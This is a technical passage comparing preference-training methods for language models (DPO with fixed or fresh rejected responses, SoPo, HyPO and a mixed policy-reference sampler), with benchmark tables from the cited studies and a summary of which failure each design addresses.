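According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, the quality of the chosen responses sets a ceiling on the policy's performance. In this example, the policy stays below that ceiling when training uses a single fresh sample. SoPo can exceed it because the reward model selects the worst of several samples, so the pushes on good and poor responses no longer cancel. Any improvement beyond the chosen data then depends on the reward model being right. The 86 per cent figure leaves out the threshold and the extra weight.

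Fixed rejected responses give the best result in the table, but only because good responses are more common in the chosen set than in the rejected set. If any other feature, such as greater length, is modestly more common in the chosen set, the same formula turns that difference into a nearly absolute preference, which is harmful when the feature doesn't reflect quality.

Fresh rejected responses remove this amplification, but the model may still overfit by memorising its training examples. When each description has only one recorded motion, $\pi_w$ gives that motion all the probability, so supervised training and the simplest mixed pairs both train the model to reproduce it exactly.

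### Chosen and rejected quality in language models

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* started its experiments from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after supervised training. For each of about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts, the researchers collected five responses and ranked them with a reward model. To test the theorem, they compared supervised training on the best responses with DPO that paired each best response with a fresh sample. The last row of the table comes from a separate experiment that paired the same best responses with the worst fixed responses.

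| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Knowledge (MMLU) | Instructions (IFEval) | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | Mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Supervised, best responses | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| DPO, best against fresh | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| DPO, best against worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

As the theorem predicts, DPO with fresh rejected responses did about as well as supervised training. It scored higher on all five tests, by at most 1.8 points, so the rejected responses may have helped a little.

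Fresh rejected responses had no general advantage over fixed ones. Models trained with them scored 1.1 points higher on AlpacaEval but lower on the other four tests. With a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, training with fixed responses gave better scores on four of the five tests, including AlpacaEval. These results are evidence against the basic idea of pairing a fixed chosen response with any fresh sample. The experiments didn't cover SoPo's selection of the worst sample or its threshold, which produced most of its gain in precision on motions.

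Other runs varied the quality of one response in each pair while keeping the other fixed. When the rejected response was always the worst, improving the chosen response from the second-lowest rank to the highest raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the chosen response was always the best, the score varied only between 33.6 and 36.5 and was highest with the worst rejected responses.

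When the quality gap is wider, the chosen response is often better too, so the researchers also tested the two effects separately. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap similar added 7.1 to 8.7 points, but widening the gap with the same chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4. This weakens the argument that online DPO's main problem is that its two responses are too close in quality. The more serious problem may be that its chosen response is only as good as the policy's best sample.

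Adding a small share of the model's own responses to the fixed data worked better than replacing every rejected response. The benefit depended on the quality of the fixed data:

| Chosen responses in the fixed data | No on-policy data | 10% on-policy | 20% on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | 34.5 | 39.4 | 39.2 |
| Low quality | 25.8 | 27.7 | 27.4 |

These are AlpacaEval scores. Mathematics scores also rose by up to 1.4 points, but truthfulness fell by about 2 points with the high-quality data. Raising the share of on-policy data from 10 to 20 per cent brought no further gain. The researchers did not test larger shares because earlier work had found that too much on-policy data can make training unstable. The results support adding a little on-policy data but do not identify the best mixture.

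### Fresh samples without labels

Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which Song and colleagues based on their coverage theorems, uses fresh, unlabelled samples only to measure a KL penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{fixed pairs}) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

At each step, the policy generates new responses to some of the prompts. If it assigns a response a higher probability than the reference policy does, the penalty pushes that probability down in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.

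The C-heavy policy produces C about five times as often as the reference does, and nearly all of its samples are C. The penalty therefore penalizes C almost constantly. It would do the same if C were an excellent response, because it measures only distance from the reference.

HyPO also does not fix the other offline problem, unbounded margins. A policy can reduce B's probability to zero and divide it proportionally between A and C. Its margin for A over B is then infinite, but its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.51, so the penalty gives little protection if the single label on that pair was wrong.

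Song and colleagues compared HyPO with DPO on TL;DR summaries, using one pass over the data and three random seeds. GPT-4 judged the results:

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO had higher win rates than DPO and stayed closer to the reference model. This result is more certain for the larger model, because the smaller model's win rates varied by about 2.5 points between seeds. Since the two methods ended at different KL divergences, the comparison doesn't show whether DPO with a larger $\beta$ would have matched HyPO.

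In the experiment on general conversation, training the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 26.0 per cent to 28.4 with DPO and 30.7 with HyPO. On MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09.

Song and colleagues also trained HyPO and DPO for five passes to test for overfitting. HyPO's KL divergence on held-out prompts stayed lower than DPO's. This shows that the penalty limits drift when the data repeat, but they did not report whether the responses were better after these longer runs.

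HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO on summaries. Song and colleagues suggest that PPO's learned reward model may generalise better than DPO's implicit one. Controlling KL on fresh responses therefore seems to recover only part of the benefit of online training.

### Sampling from a mixture of the policy and the reference

In the practical version of the mixed sampler developed by Shi and colleagues, all responses are newly generated and labelled, but the fixed reference policy helps to generate some of them. In one group of pairs, both responses come from the current policy. In the other group, they come from two different distributions:

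$$y_1 \sim \frac{\pi_\theta^{3/2}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-1/2}}{Z_1}, \qquad y_2 \sim \frac{\pi_\theta^{1/2}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1/2}}{Z_2},$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ make the probabilities sum to one. The distribution for $y_1$ exaggerates the changes that training has made, and the one for $y_2$ lies halfway between the policy and the reference. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and training has raised the probability of one from 40 to 60 per cent. The sampler then gives that token 69 per cent of the time in $y_1$ and 50 per cent in $y_2$. It approximates these distributions for whole responses by combining the two models' scores for each next token.

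If training is improving the model, $y_1$ tends to be better than $y_2$, which widens the quality gap without an old dataset. Shi and colleagues also train on preference probabilities computed from the reward model's scores, rather than on a single winner, so the loss reaches its minimum at a finite margin.

On Iterative-Prompt, a set of prompts for repeated preference training, they report these win rates against the reference model on test prompts:

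| Source of the pairs | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference (offline DPO) | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| Both from the policy (on-policy DPO) | 77.5% | 83.5% |
| One from each | 80.3% | 82.1% |
| Mixed sampler | 77.7% | 84.4% |

Pairing a response from the policy with one from the reference model did best after two rounds but fell behind after three. The mixed sampler finished 0.9 points ahead of on-policy DPO, which is less than the 1.7 points its own results varied between seeds. Its lead was clearer on Safe-RLHF, where the policy-reference pairs won 78.7 per cent of comparisons and the mixed sampler did two points better.

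The difference between the first two rows may be more informative than the mixed sampler's small lead. Shi and colleagues describe a setup in which every method, including offline DPO, generates and labels new pairs in each round. On-policy DPO still finished 4.5 points ahead of offline DPO, so the choice of sampling model mattered independently of the number of labels.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that win rates from a reward model are not enough and say they lacked the resources to run standard benchmarks.

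### Which failure each design addresses

The designs use fresh samples in different ways, so they correct different problems:

| Design | Drift to responses nobody compared | Margins without a limit | Good responses the policy rarely gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoPo | Pushes them down if the reward model scores them low | Eases the problem, because a response the policy no longer gives stops appearing as rejected | Learns from them if the dataset contains them |
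| Fixed pairs with 10–20% on-policy data | Compares some of them | Leaves the problem | Learns from them if the dataset contains them |
| HyPO | Pulls the policy back towards the reference | Leaves the problem | Learns from them if the dataset contains them |
| Mixed sampler (Shi and colleagues) | Labels them as they appear | Sets a finite target | Mostly leaves the problem |

SoPo and HyPO differ most when the policy discovers a response that is better than anything in the dataset. HyPO pulls the policy back towards the reference. SoPo does not train on the response if its score is above the threshold, but keeps training towards the dataset's example. Training with the mixed sampler can make the new response more likely, provided the annotator correctly labels it as chosen.

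None of the four designs can reach a good response that is missing from the dataset and that neither the policy nor the reference is likely to generate. Tan and colleagues' test with points on a plane does not have this problem, because they drew SoPo's chosen points from the reward distribution itself. The fixed data therefore included the distant peak that the generator rarely reached. With a real dataset, someone must first write such responses or find them through deliberate exploration of the kind XPO adds to online DPO.
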